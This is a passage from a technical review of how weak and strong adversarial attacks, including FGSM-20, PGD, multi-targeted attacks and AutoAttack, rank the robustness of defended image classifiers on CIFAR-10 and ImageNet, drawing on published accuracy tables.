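The twelve networks form 66 pairs, and FGSM-20 puts 14 of them in the wrong order. Each of the 14 pairs an adversarially trained network with one trained by another method, and FGSM-20 always ranks the adversarially trained one higher. It correctly orders all networks trained by the same method. On this evidence, an evaluation that takes little compute can be good enough for comparing versions of one method, but not for comparing a new method with adversarial training, as many papers on defences do.

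The long untargeted attack is only slightly better at predicting the multi-targeted ranking. Its ranking of the networks correlates at 0.98 with FGSM-20's but at 0.76 with the multi-targeted one, and it still puts 11 pairs in the wrong order. Among the best eight networks, its correlation with the multi-targeted ranking is 0.19. Two attacks can therefore agree closely because they fail on the same networks.

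A weaker attack is not always a worse guide to the ranking. Qin and colleagues also ran DeepFool, an older attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear, on one softplus network per method. The accuracies were 65.87% for local linearity, 64.29% for adversarial training, 63.4% for TRADES and 58.73% for CURE. These are 13 to 16 points above the multi-targeted results, so DeepFool was much weaker than FGSM-20. But it ranked local linearity first, and its only ranking error was to place adversarial training above TRADES. The drops in accuracy from DeepFool to the multi-targeted attack were larger than those from FGSM-20, but much more even across the networks. With only four networks, DeepFool's better ranking could be luck.

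### Drops by training method

The drop in accuracy from FGSM-20 to the multi-targeted attack can be split into two parts, the drop from FGSM-20 to the untargeted attack and the drop from the untargeted attack to the multi-targeted one. The ranges below are in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies that Qin and colleagues report.

| Training | Networks | FGSM-20 to untargeted | Untargeted to multi-targeted | Total drop |
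|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 3 | 1.17–1.62 | 0.92–1.12 | 2.15–2.54 |
| CURE, published | 1 | 0.89 | 1.30 | 2.19 |
| Local linearity | 2 | 1.25–1.49 | 1.86–2.14 | 3.11–3.63 |
| CURE, retrained | 2 | 1.28–1.72 | 1.85–2.18 | 3.13–3.90 |
| Adversarial, published | 1 | 2.97 | 1.38 | 4.35 |
| Adversarial, retrained | 3 | 2.68–3.98 | 5.17–5.47 | 7.97–9.43 |

All four adversarially trained networks lose more accuracy than the rest at the first stage. At the second, the retrained networks lose over 5 points, while no other network loses more than 2.2. This fits the theory that an untargeted attack can converge while raising the score of a wrong class that it cannot push above the correct one.

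Neither stage isolates a single cause, because each changes several settings at once. Besides changing the targets, the second allows nine times as much computation and replaces a decreasing step size with a constant one.

Qin and colleagues also plotted accuracy against attack strength for the 28-layer networks. Under the untargeted attack at the start of the plot, accuracy was 54.43% with adversarial training and 53.32% with local linearity. The full untargeted attack lowered these figures by only another 0.47 and 0.33 points, so most of the first-stage drop came before the last increases in steps and restarts.

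If the drop in accuracy from the weak attack to the stronger one depended only on the defence method, it would be easy to correct for. Subtracting the average drop across all twelve networks, 4.4 points, from each network's accuracy under the weak attack gives estimates that are wrong by up to 5 points. Subtracting the average drop for each method, calculated separately for published and retrained networks, brings every estimate within 1 point, but partly because the averages are tested on the same few networks used to calculate them.

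A small drop also doesn't mean that a network is robust. The published CURE network drops by only 2.19 points but has the lowest accuracy under every attack. When Qin and colleagues left out the penalty on the predicted change and trained a 28-layer network with only the linearity penalty, the second-stage drop shrank from 1.86 to 1.04 points, but multi-targeted accuracy also fell, from 51.13% to 49.38%.

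### What twelve related networks cannot establish

The twelve networks come from four methods, so they provide less evidence than twelve unrelated defences would. One group also chose them, trained most of them on a shared learning-rate schedule, and tested them on one dataset. The three retrained adversarial networks account for 13 of the 14 misordered pairs, and removing them raises the rank correlation from 0.67 to 0.98. The result therefore depends heavily on how many networks of that kind the table includes.

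The large drop should not be attributed to adversarial training in general, because the published adversarial network loses only 1.38 points in the second stage, compared with more than 5 for the retrained ones. Qin and colleagues credit their higher accuracies largely to the learning-rate schedule, but the comparison cannot show whether the schedule also caused the larger drops.

The table also gives only one figure per network, with no spread over repeated training runs. Newer work suggests how large that spread might be. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under strong attacks varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.20 points, on a smaller network. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports up to 0.58 points at the same budget on a 28-layer wide residual network. By either measure,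 variation between runs could easily explain the 0.3-point gaps between some of the other networks, but not the 3-point lead of local linearity over adversarial training.

The training run occasionally matters far more than this. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained models with TRADES on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the dataset, changing only the random seed. Their weak attack was ten-step PGD (PGD-10).

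| TRADES run | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.41% | 20.27% | 4.14 |
| Unstable | 28.72% | 10.42% | 18.30 |

The unstable run has higher accuracy under the weak attack but is about half as robust under the strong one. Gradient masking is probably the cause, because the run's loss surface was jagged and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy more than PGD did. Li and colleagues found this kind of overestimation in 7 of 10 runs with a penalty weight of 3 and a batch size of 256, but in none with a weight of 6. Whether the drop from weak to strong attack is small therefore depends on the particular TRADES network, and changing the settings or just the seed can make it large.

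### Eight networks in almost the right order

In a second comparison, accuracy under the weaker attack predicts the ranking under the stronger one much better. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) added unlabelled pictures to adversarial training. They took the pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, and an ordinary classifier predicted their labels. They report both FGSM-20 and multi-targeted accuracy for eight networks, and the drops are calculated from these figures.

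| Network | FGSM-20 | Multi-targeted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, published | 47.04% | 44.54% | 2.50 |
| Adversarial, retrained, 34 layers | 52.93% | 47.10% | 5.83 |
| TRADES, published | 57.11% | 52.58% | 4.53 |
| 500,000 extra images, 34 layers | 58.04% | 48.99% | 9.05 |
| 100,000 extra images, 34 layers | 59.41% | 52.64% | 6.77 |
| 200,000 extra images, 34 layers | 62.18% | 53.35% | 8.83 |
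| 200,000 extra images, 70 layers | 62.89% | 55.04% | 7.85 |
| 200,000 extra images, 106 layers | 63.65% | 56.30% | 7.35 |

Here the rank correlation is 0.98. Only one pair is ranked wrongly under FGSM-20, with the network that used 500,000 extra images placed above published TRADES. The drops are about as uneven as before, ranging from 2.5 to 9 points, but the networks are further apart. Their FGSM-20 accuracies span 16.6 points, so even a 6-point difference between two drops rarely reverses a pair. The best eight networks of Qin and colleagues span only 6.3 points under FGSM-20, while their drops differ by up to 7.3 points.

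But a weak attack can rank models correctly and still badly exaggerate the gains. On 34-layer networks, adding 200,000 images appears to improve on published TRADES by 5.07 points under FGSM-20, but by only 0.77 points under the multi-targeted attack. The 106-layer network's lead shrinks less, from 6.54 points to 3.72. A reader who saw only the FGSM-20 results would attribute most of the improvement to the extra images, but under the multi-targeted attack the extra layers account for more of it.

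These results also show that the drops Qin and colleagues measured transfer poorly to other networks. Their three TRADES networks drop by 2.4 points on average, but published TRADES drops by 4.53. Their retrained adversarial networks drop by 8.5 points on average, but the one that Uesato and colleagues retrained drops by 5.83. Using those averages as corrections would overestimate the accuracy of published TRADES by about 2 points and underestimate that of Uesato and colleagues' network by almost 3.

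The reported accuracy of a single network under the weak attack can vary between papers. Both papers list the published adversarial network at 44.54% under the multi-targeted attack, but its FGSM-20 accuracy is 47.04% in one and 48.89% in the other, so its drop is either 2.50 or 4.35 points. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes this kind of evaluation as particularly sensitive to the attack's configuration and implementation. Anyone using a past drop to correct a new FGSM-20 result would need to check that both evaluations used the same settings.

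### A large drop without obvious masking

Uesato and colleagues examined their 106-layer network most closely. Its accuracy was 63.65% under FGSM-20, 61.10% under untargeted PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts, and 56.30% under the multi-targeted attack. Untargeted PGD therefore failed on at least 480 of the 10,000 test images even though a perturbation within the budget could make the network misclassify them.

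Most of the checks for gradient masking found little evidence of it. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from loss values alone, left 64.9% accuracy, so it was weaker than the gradient-based attack. On randomly chosen images, PGD converged quickly and different restarts ended at nearly the same loss. Someone who ran only these checks could reasonably have concluded that 61.10% was close to the worst-case accuracy.

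They then plotted the loss around four images on which only the multi-targeted attack had succeeded. The surfaces were fairly smooth, but from a large part of the box the gradient led towards one side of the plot while the misclassified region lay in another direction. This is the same failure as in the V-shaped example from the theory, but in a deep network. Masking may still contribute, since the final loss varied between restarts on two of the images where only the multi-targeted attack succeeded.

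This network may resist untargeted search so well because its training made it harder to attack through the margin loss. Uesato and colleagues trained it against ten-step untargeted PGD on that loss, which their long untargeted attack also maximises. In the later AutoAttack evaluation, a 100-step cross-entropy attack without restarts reduced accuracy to 60.17%, further than the long margin-loss attack did. The two attacks also choose their step sizes differently, though, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the loss explains the difference.

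### What steps, restarts and targets each bought

The published TRADES network is the best case for examining the components of a strong attack separately, because several groups have attacked it. Gowal and colleagues compared their results with the TRADES leaderboard figure, all at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The numbers of gradient evaluations below are maximums calculated from the attack settings.

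| Attack on published TRADES | Gradient evaluations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain signed-gradient PGD, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 56.53% |
| Tuned PGD, 50 steps, 20 restarts | 1,000 | 54.05% |
| Tuned PGD, 1,000 steps, 180 restarts | 180,000 | 53.70% |
| Multi-targeted, 1,000 steps, 20 restarts per class | 180,000 | 53.07% |

Adding steps alone lowered accuracy only slightly, even with 50 times as much computation. Uesato and colleagues measured 57.11% with 20 plain steps, so increasing to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points. Their budget of 8/255 is about 1% larger than 0.031, and adjusting for this would bring the drop to roughly 0.9 points.

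The largest gain in the table, 2.48 points, came from using the same 1,000 gradient evaluations differently. Gowal and colleagues searched over optimisers, losses and step sizes and divided the computation among 20 restarts, so the restarts can explain only part of the gain. The choice of loss probably matters a lot. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested the same network and reported 55.21% accuracy under a weaker attack and 53.27% under attacks with better losses.

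After tuning, using 180 times as much computation lowered accuracy by only 0.35 points. Changing the targets then lowered it by another 0.63 points without any additional computation. All of Gowal and colleagues' attacks combined reduced accuracy to 53.05%, so the other attacks succeeded on almost no images that the multi-targeted attack had missed.

Tuning the attack, the most valuable change on the other published network, made almost no difference on the published adversarial network. Its leaderboard accuracy was 45.21%, measured with 20 steps and 10 restarts, and tuning the attack with the same amount of computation gave 45.18%. Increasing the tuned attack to 1,000 steps and 180 restarts lowered accuracy to 44.51%, and the multi-targeted attack lowered it to 44.05% with as much computation as the longer attack.

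Gowal and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks, including the two published ones, and found that accuracy under untargeted PGD levelled off early as they added restarts. On the published adversarial network, a multi-targeted attack with one restart per class was more effective than an untargeted attack with hundreds of restarts, and they report the same pattern on the other three. Uesato and colleagues found that 200 steps with 20 restarts slightly outperformed 100 steps with 1,000 restarts, which used 25 times as much computation. These results agree with the earlier estimate that a random start seldom changes which wrong class scores highest.

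Gowal and colleagues repeated their MNIST gradient test on three robust CIFAR-10 networks and found that these were more nearly linear inside the box than the MNIST networks. The guarantee for multi-targeted search holds when scores are linear, so the search should do well on networks like these, which helps explain why separate targets work better.

The multi-targeted attack also clearly beat untargeted PGD on three of the four networks when it targeted only the two highest-scoring wrong classes instead of all nine. Each attack used 8,000 gradient evaluations. This suggests that on many of the images that untargeted search missed, the class that could be made to win was already one of the top two wrong classes. The exception was the published adversarial network, where even targeting all nine gained only about half a point.

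## Controlled comparisons on ImageNet

A full multi-targeted attack on ImageNet needs 999 searches per image, so researchers instead run only an untargeted attack, target one wrong class picked at random, or target just the highest-scoring wrong classes. As a result, there are fewer direct measurements of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet, and some early results don't measure robust accuracy at all.

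### What a random target measures

Early ImageNet studies often reported how frequently an attack could make the classifier output a randomly chosen class. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, for example, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) took 1,000 validation images and drew one target for each from the 999 wrong classes. Developers also trained networks against random targets, a practice Gowal and colleagues describe as usual for ImageNet at a budget of 16/255.

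Let $r_i$ be the number of wrong classes that some permitted change can make the classifier output on image $i$. A perfect search for a random target succeeds on that image with probability $r_i/999$, so the expected success rate over $n$ images is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r_i}{999}$$

Worst-case robust accuracy is the share of images with no reachable classes ($r_i = 0$), and it can vary widely at the same random-target success rate. If every image has four reachable classes, random targets succeed 0.4% of the time and robust accuracy is zero. If a tenth of the images have 40 reachable classes and the rest have none, the success rate is again 0.4%, but robust accuracy is 90%.

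Qin and colleagues report both measures for ResNet-152 networks on the first 1,000 test images. They compare adversarial training and local linearity regularisation with feature denoising, a 2018 method that adds noise-filtering blocks to an adversarially trained network. They trained all the 4/255 networks themselves, but at 16/255 they used published networks for adversarial training and feature denoising.

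| Budget | Training | No attack | Untargeted | Random target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | Feature denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | Local linearity | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | Linearity penalty only | 71.4% | 41.3% | 1.9% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | Feature denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
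| 16/255 | Local linearity | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

At 16/255, the targeted attack fails to reach the random class on 60% of images with the adversarially trained network. This failure rate greatly overstates the network's robustness, because its accuracy under the untargeted attack is only 6.3%. The gap is larger at 4/255, where the targeted attack reaches the random class on 5 of 1,000 images but the network misclassifies 603 under the untargeted attack.

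Ranking networks by random-target success can also give the wrong order. The network trained with only the linearity penalty has the second-highest untargeted accuracy of the four at 4/255, but random-target attacks succeed on it about four times as often as on the others. They succeed on four or five images for each of the other three networks, even though the untargeted accuracies of those networks differ by up to 8.1 points.

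### How far to trust the 47%

The table doesn't show how much accuracy drops from a weak attack to a strong one, because Qin and colleagues list no ImageNet results for FGSM-20 or the multi-targeted attack. They did plot accuracy under the untargeted attack as its steps and restarts increased. Local linearity stayed well above adversarial training and ended at 47.2%, compared with 39.7%.

The CIFAR-10 results suggest that 47% overstates the local linearity network's worst-case accuracy on ImageNet, since every CIFAR-10 network lost between 0.9 and 5.5 points when the attack changed from untargeted to multi-targeted. The network's lead over adversarial training is more reliable, because the order would reverse only if it lost over 7 points more than the adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, the losses of any two networks differed by at most 4.6 points, and the retrained adversarial networks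 lost the most, so a multi-targeted attack could well have widened the lead on ImageNet.

Adversarial training and feature denoising are only 0.8 points apart at 4/255, so a stronger attack could reverse their order. At 16/255, all three networks have accuracy below 8%, and Qin and colleagues suspect that this budget is too large for a meaningful test.

### The denoising network under a multi-targeted attack

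Gowal and colleagues ran multi-targeted attacks on ImageNet, targeting only the highest-scoring wrong classes. They tested the published plain and denoising networks at 16/255, and a third network that they had trained themselves to favour robustness over ordinary accuracy. All three had been trained against attacks with random targets. As on CIFAR-10, both attacks used the same amount of computation.

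Targeting just the top two wrong classes lowered accuracy more than untargeted PGD did on all three networks. Of the two published networks, the denoising one had looked more robust under untargeted PGD and in its developers' tests with random targets. Under the stronger, multi-targeted attack, the two were level, with no advantage from the denoising blocks.

Gowal and colleagues explain this by the number of wrong classes an attack can reach. If random targets succeed less often on the denoising network, it has fewer reachable wrong classes. In their simulation with random linear classifiers, untargeted PGD missed more mistakes when fewer classes were reachable. Untargeted PGD would then overestimate the denoising network's accuracy by more than the plain network's.

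The first part of this explanation fits the random-target results, but the difference is small. By the formula above, success rates of 38% and 40% correspond to about 380 and 400 reachable classes per image. These are averages, but the explanation depends on the number of reachable classes for images where untargeted PGD failed. Gowal and colleagues don't report that number for ImageNet, so the second part relies on the simulation. A direct test would take little compute, because it needs all 999 searches only on the images where the untargeted attack failed. In the evaluation by Qin and colleagues, there were 75 such images for the denoising network.

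The gap may also have shrunk simply because the stronger attack pushed both networks close to zero. The untargeted accuracies in that evaluation were 7.5% and 6.3%, a difference of 12 images. Two accuracies this low can't differ by much, whatever caused the original difference.

Other evidence for the denoising blocks is weak. The versions that Qin and colleagues trained at 4/255 showed no advantage over plain adversarial training. Dong and colleagues found the denoising network the most robust of eight ImageNet models under untargeted gradient attacks, but they attributed its result to adversarial training, and the other seven models did not include the same network without the blocks.

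### Attacking only the highest-scoring classes

Limiting a multi-targeted attack to a few classes makes it practical to run on ImageNet. Each of AutoAttack's two targeted attacks tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet. A lower-scoring class can be easier to reach if its score rises faster as the image changes.

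For linear scores there is an exact rule. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of $z_t - z_y$, the score of wrong class $t$ minus the score of the true class. Moving every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in its best direction raises this difference by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in $g_t$, written $\|g_t\|_1$. If pixel values can move freely within the budget, class $t$ can overtake the true class exactly when

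$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{\|g_t\|_1} < \varepsilon$$

Suppose one class trails by 2 points and can gain 10 points per unit of budget, while another trails by 3 and can gain 30. The first needs a budget of 0.2 and the second only 0.1, so an attack that ranks classes by score would try them in the wrong order.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the classes by a ratio of this kind. MALT takes the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, divides each score gap by the length of the corresponding gradient, and attacks the nine classes with the smallest ratios. They derive the ratio for straight-line distance, so it is only an approximation under the maximum norm. They show two ImageNet images on which all of AutoAttack failed and MALT succeeded. The target classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

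Such images were rare. The researchers tested Swin-L, one of the strongest networks on RobustBench, with the same gradient attack and two ways of choosing the nine targets. Accuracy was 59.94% when they chose targets by score and 59.84% when they chose by the ratio, a difference of five images in the 5,000-image test set. Across five robust ImageNet networks, MALT left accuracy 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points lower than the complete AutoAttack did, whose untargeted attacks can also find lower-scoring classes.

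The choice of loss affected accuracy more than the choice of target classes. With MALT's targets on Swin-L, switching from a rescaled logit margin to cross-entropy raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points, from 59.84% to 60.52%. This increase is almost seven times the difference between the two ways of choosing targets.

Melamed and colleagues also computed the ratio for all 1,000 classes instead of the top 100, and accuracy stayed at 59.84%. This makes it less likely that a good target was ranked far down the list. But the attack still tried only nine classes per image, and the ratio could give a low rank to a class whose score rises slowly at first and then faster. Ruling this out would require searching all the remaining classes for the images still classified correctly.

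The ratio relies on gradients at the original image, so it works best if those gradients change little within the budget. Melamed and colleagues measured this change along the attack direction for Swin-L and a CIFAR-100 network. The average relative change was nearly the same for both, although an ImageNet input has 150,528 values and a CIFAR-100 input has 3,072. The budgets differed, at 4/255 and 8/255, but this evidence suggests that a larger image doesn't by itself make a network less linear or targeted search less reliable.

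### Drops on current networks

Robust accuracy on ImageNet has risen since 2019. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that current RobustBench networks score 26% to 64% under AutoAttack at 4/255, so the best are well above the 47% that Qin and colleagues measured with a weaker attack. The CIFAR-10 range is almost identical, at 27% to 64%, but with twice the perturbation budget.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracies for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks under both 100-step PGD (PGD-100) and AutoAttack. Both attacks used the same 1,000 images and a budget of 4/255. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures. The final column is the share of images broken by AutoAttack that PGD-100 failed to break, excluding images the network misclassified without an attack.

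| Network | No attack | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Drop | Missed by PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 4.3 | 15% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 | 10% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 1.6 | 9% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 1.6 | 9% |

PGD-100 ranks all four networks in the same order as the stronger attack. This is a fairly easy test, since the closest pair is 2.2 points apart under PGD-100 and both networks drop by the same amount under the stronger attack. Across all four, the drops differ by up to 2.7 points, so PGD-100 could misorder networks whose accuracies are closer than that, and many networks on a leaderboard are.

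In percentage points, these drops are smaller than the worst ones on CIFAR-10, where the three adversarially trained networks that Qin and colleagues retrained lost 8.0 to 9.4 points between FGSM-20 and the multi-targeted attack. The TRADES and local linearity networks lost 2.2 to 3.6, which is within the range of the four ImageNet drops. The weak attacks differ, though, because PGD-100 takes five times as many steps as FGSM-20. Each PGD-100 step also moves a pixel value by 1/255, a quarter of the budget, according to the settings in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). Some of the ImageNet drops may therefore come partly from steps that are too coarse.

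The difference between the datasets largely disappears when the drop is measured as a share of the vulnerable images. PGD-100 missed 9% to 15% of them on the four ImageNet networks, and FGSM-20 missed 5% to 24% on the twelve CIFAR-10 networks. ImageNet drops may look smaller partly because fewer images are vulnerable at 4/255.

The smaller budget could also make the search easier. For a given network and image, the local linearity measure $\gamma$ cannot rise when the budget shrinks. Comparing CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with ImageNet at 4/255 therefore can't isolate the effect of having more classes.

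Among the four ImageNet networks, PGD-100 missed the largest share of vulnerable images on ResNet-101, the least robust, and about the same share on the two most robust. This doesn't match the simulation with random linear classifiers, which suggested that a weak attack might miss a larger share on better networks. However, ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule and a different optimiser, so robustness is not the only difference.

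These moderate drops come from adversarially trained networks and should not be assumed for other networks. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), the accuracy of ImageNet encoders fell by 1.9 to 35.3 points when PGD went from 10 to 200 steps. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 comparison of image classifiers, used FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. Most of its conclusions about training methods and architectures were the same under AutoAttack. In two setups, robustness improved under the weaker attacks but not under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant.

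## Surveys that re-tested many defences with one strong attack

The comparisons so far cover small groups of networks, often trained by the same researchers who attacked them. Broader evidence requires testing many defences from many groups with the same strong attack. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack for this purpose in 2020 and ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, as they report in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*.

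### How AutoAttack works

Badly chosen attack settings were one reason published accuracies were too high, so Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in AutoAttack in advance. AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail to make the model misclassify it.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Search per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | yes | one untargeted run of 100 steps |
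| Auto-PGD on the logit ratio | yes | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes |
| FAB | yes | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes |
| Square Attack | no | one run of 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD is projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. With a large step, the search covers the whole box of permitted changes but can't settle on a peak. With a small one, it settles on whatever peak is near the starting point. Auto-PGD begins with a step of $2\varepsilon$, which can carry a pixel value from one side of the box to the other, and reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size at a checkpoint in either of two cases:

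- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best loss hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step size, the search returns to the best image found so far. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks, running each attack with 100 steps and five restarts. The table shows average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD and under the fixed-step version that most often did best.

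| Loss | Fixed step | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Logit ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered average accuracy by about 4 to 5.5 points, while controlling the step size lowered it by only 0.8 to 1.9 points.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

The logit ratio in the table is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein introduced. It divides the usual margin by the gap between the highest score, $z_{\pi_1}$, and the third-highest, $z_{\pi_3}$:

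$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

In the earlier example, the network gives the true class a score of 4 and the wrong classes 3 and 1, so the DLR loss is $-(4-3)/(4-1)$, or about −0.33. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes neither the network's predictions nor the DLR loss, but the margin loss goes from −1 to −100 and the cross-entropy falls from 0.35 to about $10^{-44}$. Single-precision arithmetic can barely represent a number that small, so the computed gradient may be exactly zero. PGD with signed gradients can still use a tiny gradient, but a zero gradient gives it no direction.

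The loss divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If it used the second-highest score instead, it would equal −1 for every correctly classified image, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

One CIFAR-10 network in the survey shows how much the scale can matter. Its accuracy was 81.30% without an attack, 79.67% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, and 41.16% under the targeted attack on the DLR loss. When Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a constant before attacking, far fewer gradient entries were zero and PGD on cross-entropy gave a much lower accuracy. Dividing by a constant doesn't change any prediction, so the apparent robustness came from gradient entries being rounded to zero.

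### FAB and Square Attack

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. At each step, it treats the boundary between the true class and one wrong class as flat and moves towards it. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within the perturbation budget. FAB uses the gradients of the class scores directly, and it sometimes works on networks where gradient masking makes PGD fail.

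Square Attack uses only the classifier's output scores. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. On CIFAR-10 it is usually the weakest of the four attacks, but masked gradients don't affect it.

The four attacks are useful together because three of them fail badly on some network. Cross-entropy Auto-PGD left accuracy up to 89 points higher than the best single attack on the same network did, Square Attack up to 70 points higher and FAB up to 59. For targeted Auto-PGD, the gap was never more than 12 points.

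### How far the published figures fell

On 48 of the 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The median fall, calculated from the published and measured figures, was 3.9 points. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points on 13 networks and by more than 30 on eight of these. The exception was the local linearity network, for which Qin and colleagues had already reported accuracy under a multi-targeted attack.

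The large drops in accuracy were mostly in certain kinds of defence. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at a budget of 8/255, sixteen lost less than 6 points. Nearly all of these use fairly standard adversarial training, some with extra data. The other nine lost 11.5 to 40 points. Five of them replace the usual training attack with another way of altering the images, and the other four use a different training loss, restrict the network's internal features, or penalise its gradients.

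Defences that add randomness did even worse. Croce and Hein list nine results for them, and in seven, accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Their attack on these networks averaged 20 gradient computations at every step to partly cancel out the randomness. The six networks trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean (L2) size lost at most 6.8 points.

The published accuracies also poorly predicted how the networks would rank under AutoAttack. Across the 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the rank correlation between published accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.38. The two networks with the highest published accuracies, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.45% and 26.93% under AutoAttack and ranked 17th and 22nd.

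The weak attack differed from paper to paper, though, and some papers used only part of the test set. One defence's accuracy could therefore fall further than another's just because its developers had used a weaker evaluation.

### The same untargeted attack on every network

Croce and Hein also list results for each attack separately, which removes this problem. The table shows ten CIFAR-10 networks and the only ImageNet network they tested under the maximum norm. Both untargeted attacks are Auto-PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, so they differ only in the loss function. The targeted attack also takes 100 steps, with one run for each of nine wrong classes.

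| Defence | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Untargeted, DLR | Targeted, DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled images, 28 layers | 61.47% | 60.64% | 59.54% | 59.53% |
| Unlabelled images, 106 layers | 59.86% | 62.03% | 56.27% | 56.03% |
| TRADES, published | 55.08% | 54.04% | 53.10% | 53.08% |
| Local linearity, 40 layers | 55.45% | 55.46% | 52.85% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial, published | 44.56% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
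| Free adversarial training | 43.30% | 44.56% | 41.64% | 41.47% |
| Max-margin training | 49.36% | 50.26% | 41.74% | 41.44% |
| Feature scattering | 62.03% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 69.36% | 49.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 54.80% | 48.41% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| ImageNet, adversarial ResNet-50 | 30.9% | 32.0% | 27.7% | 27.6% |

The perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (0.031 for TRADES) and 4/255 for ImageNet. Free adversarial training is a faster form of ordinary adversarial training. Max-margin training is meant to increase the size of the smallest change to each image that makes the model misclassify it.

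Under the untargeted attack on cross-entropy, adversarial interpolation scores more than 7 points higher than any other defence in the table. Under AutoAttack, it ranks below eight of the other nine CIFAR-10 networks. Switching the untargeted attack to the DLR loss exposes much of the weakness, but feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and sensible adversarial learning still score 2 to 3 points above the published adversarial network. Under AutoAttack, they score 7 to 10 points below it.

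Results for all four columns exist for 24 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. For the untargeted attack on cross-entropy, the squared rank differences from AutoAttack add up to 2,068, which gives a rank correlation of

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 2068}{24 \times 575} \approx 0.10$$

The correlation rises to 0.88 with the DLR loss, even though the number of steps and restarts is the same. It is above 0.99 with the targeted attack, but this is partly because that attack is one of the four that make up AutoAttack.

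Seven networks cause almost all of the disorder in the ranking under cross-entropy. On each of these, the attack overstates accuracy by more than 10 points. For the remaining 17, the rank correlation is 0.97, and the drops in accuracy range from 0.5 to 7.9 points. An evaluation that takes little compute therefore ranks most of these networks well, but identifying the seven exceptions requires a stronger attack, or at least one with a different loss.

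Across the 24 networks, accuracy is on average 4.2 points lower under the targeted DLR attack than under the untargeted one, with differences ranging from 0.5 to 12.5 points. Some of the difference may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack uses 900 gradient evaluations over nine runs and the untargeted attack uses 500 over five. Croce and Hein found the targeted attack stronger on 35 of the 36 networks they tested on datasets other than MNIST, but on only two of the nine they tested on MNIST. The MNIST result fits the earlier finding that targeting classes separately helps less when a network is far from linear.

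Uesato and colleagues' 106-layer network again resists untargeted search unusually well. It ranks first of the 24 under the untargeted DLR attack but second under AutoAttack, 3.5 points behind the 28-layer network that also used unlabelled images.

### A check on the earlier multi-targeted results

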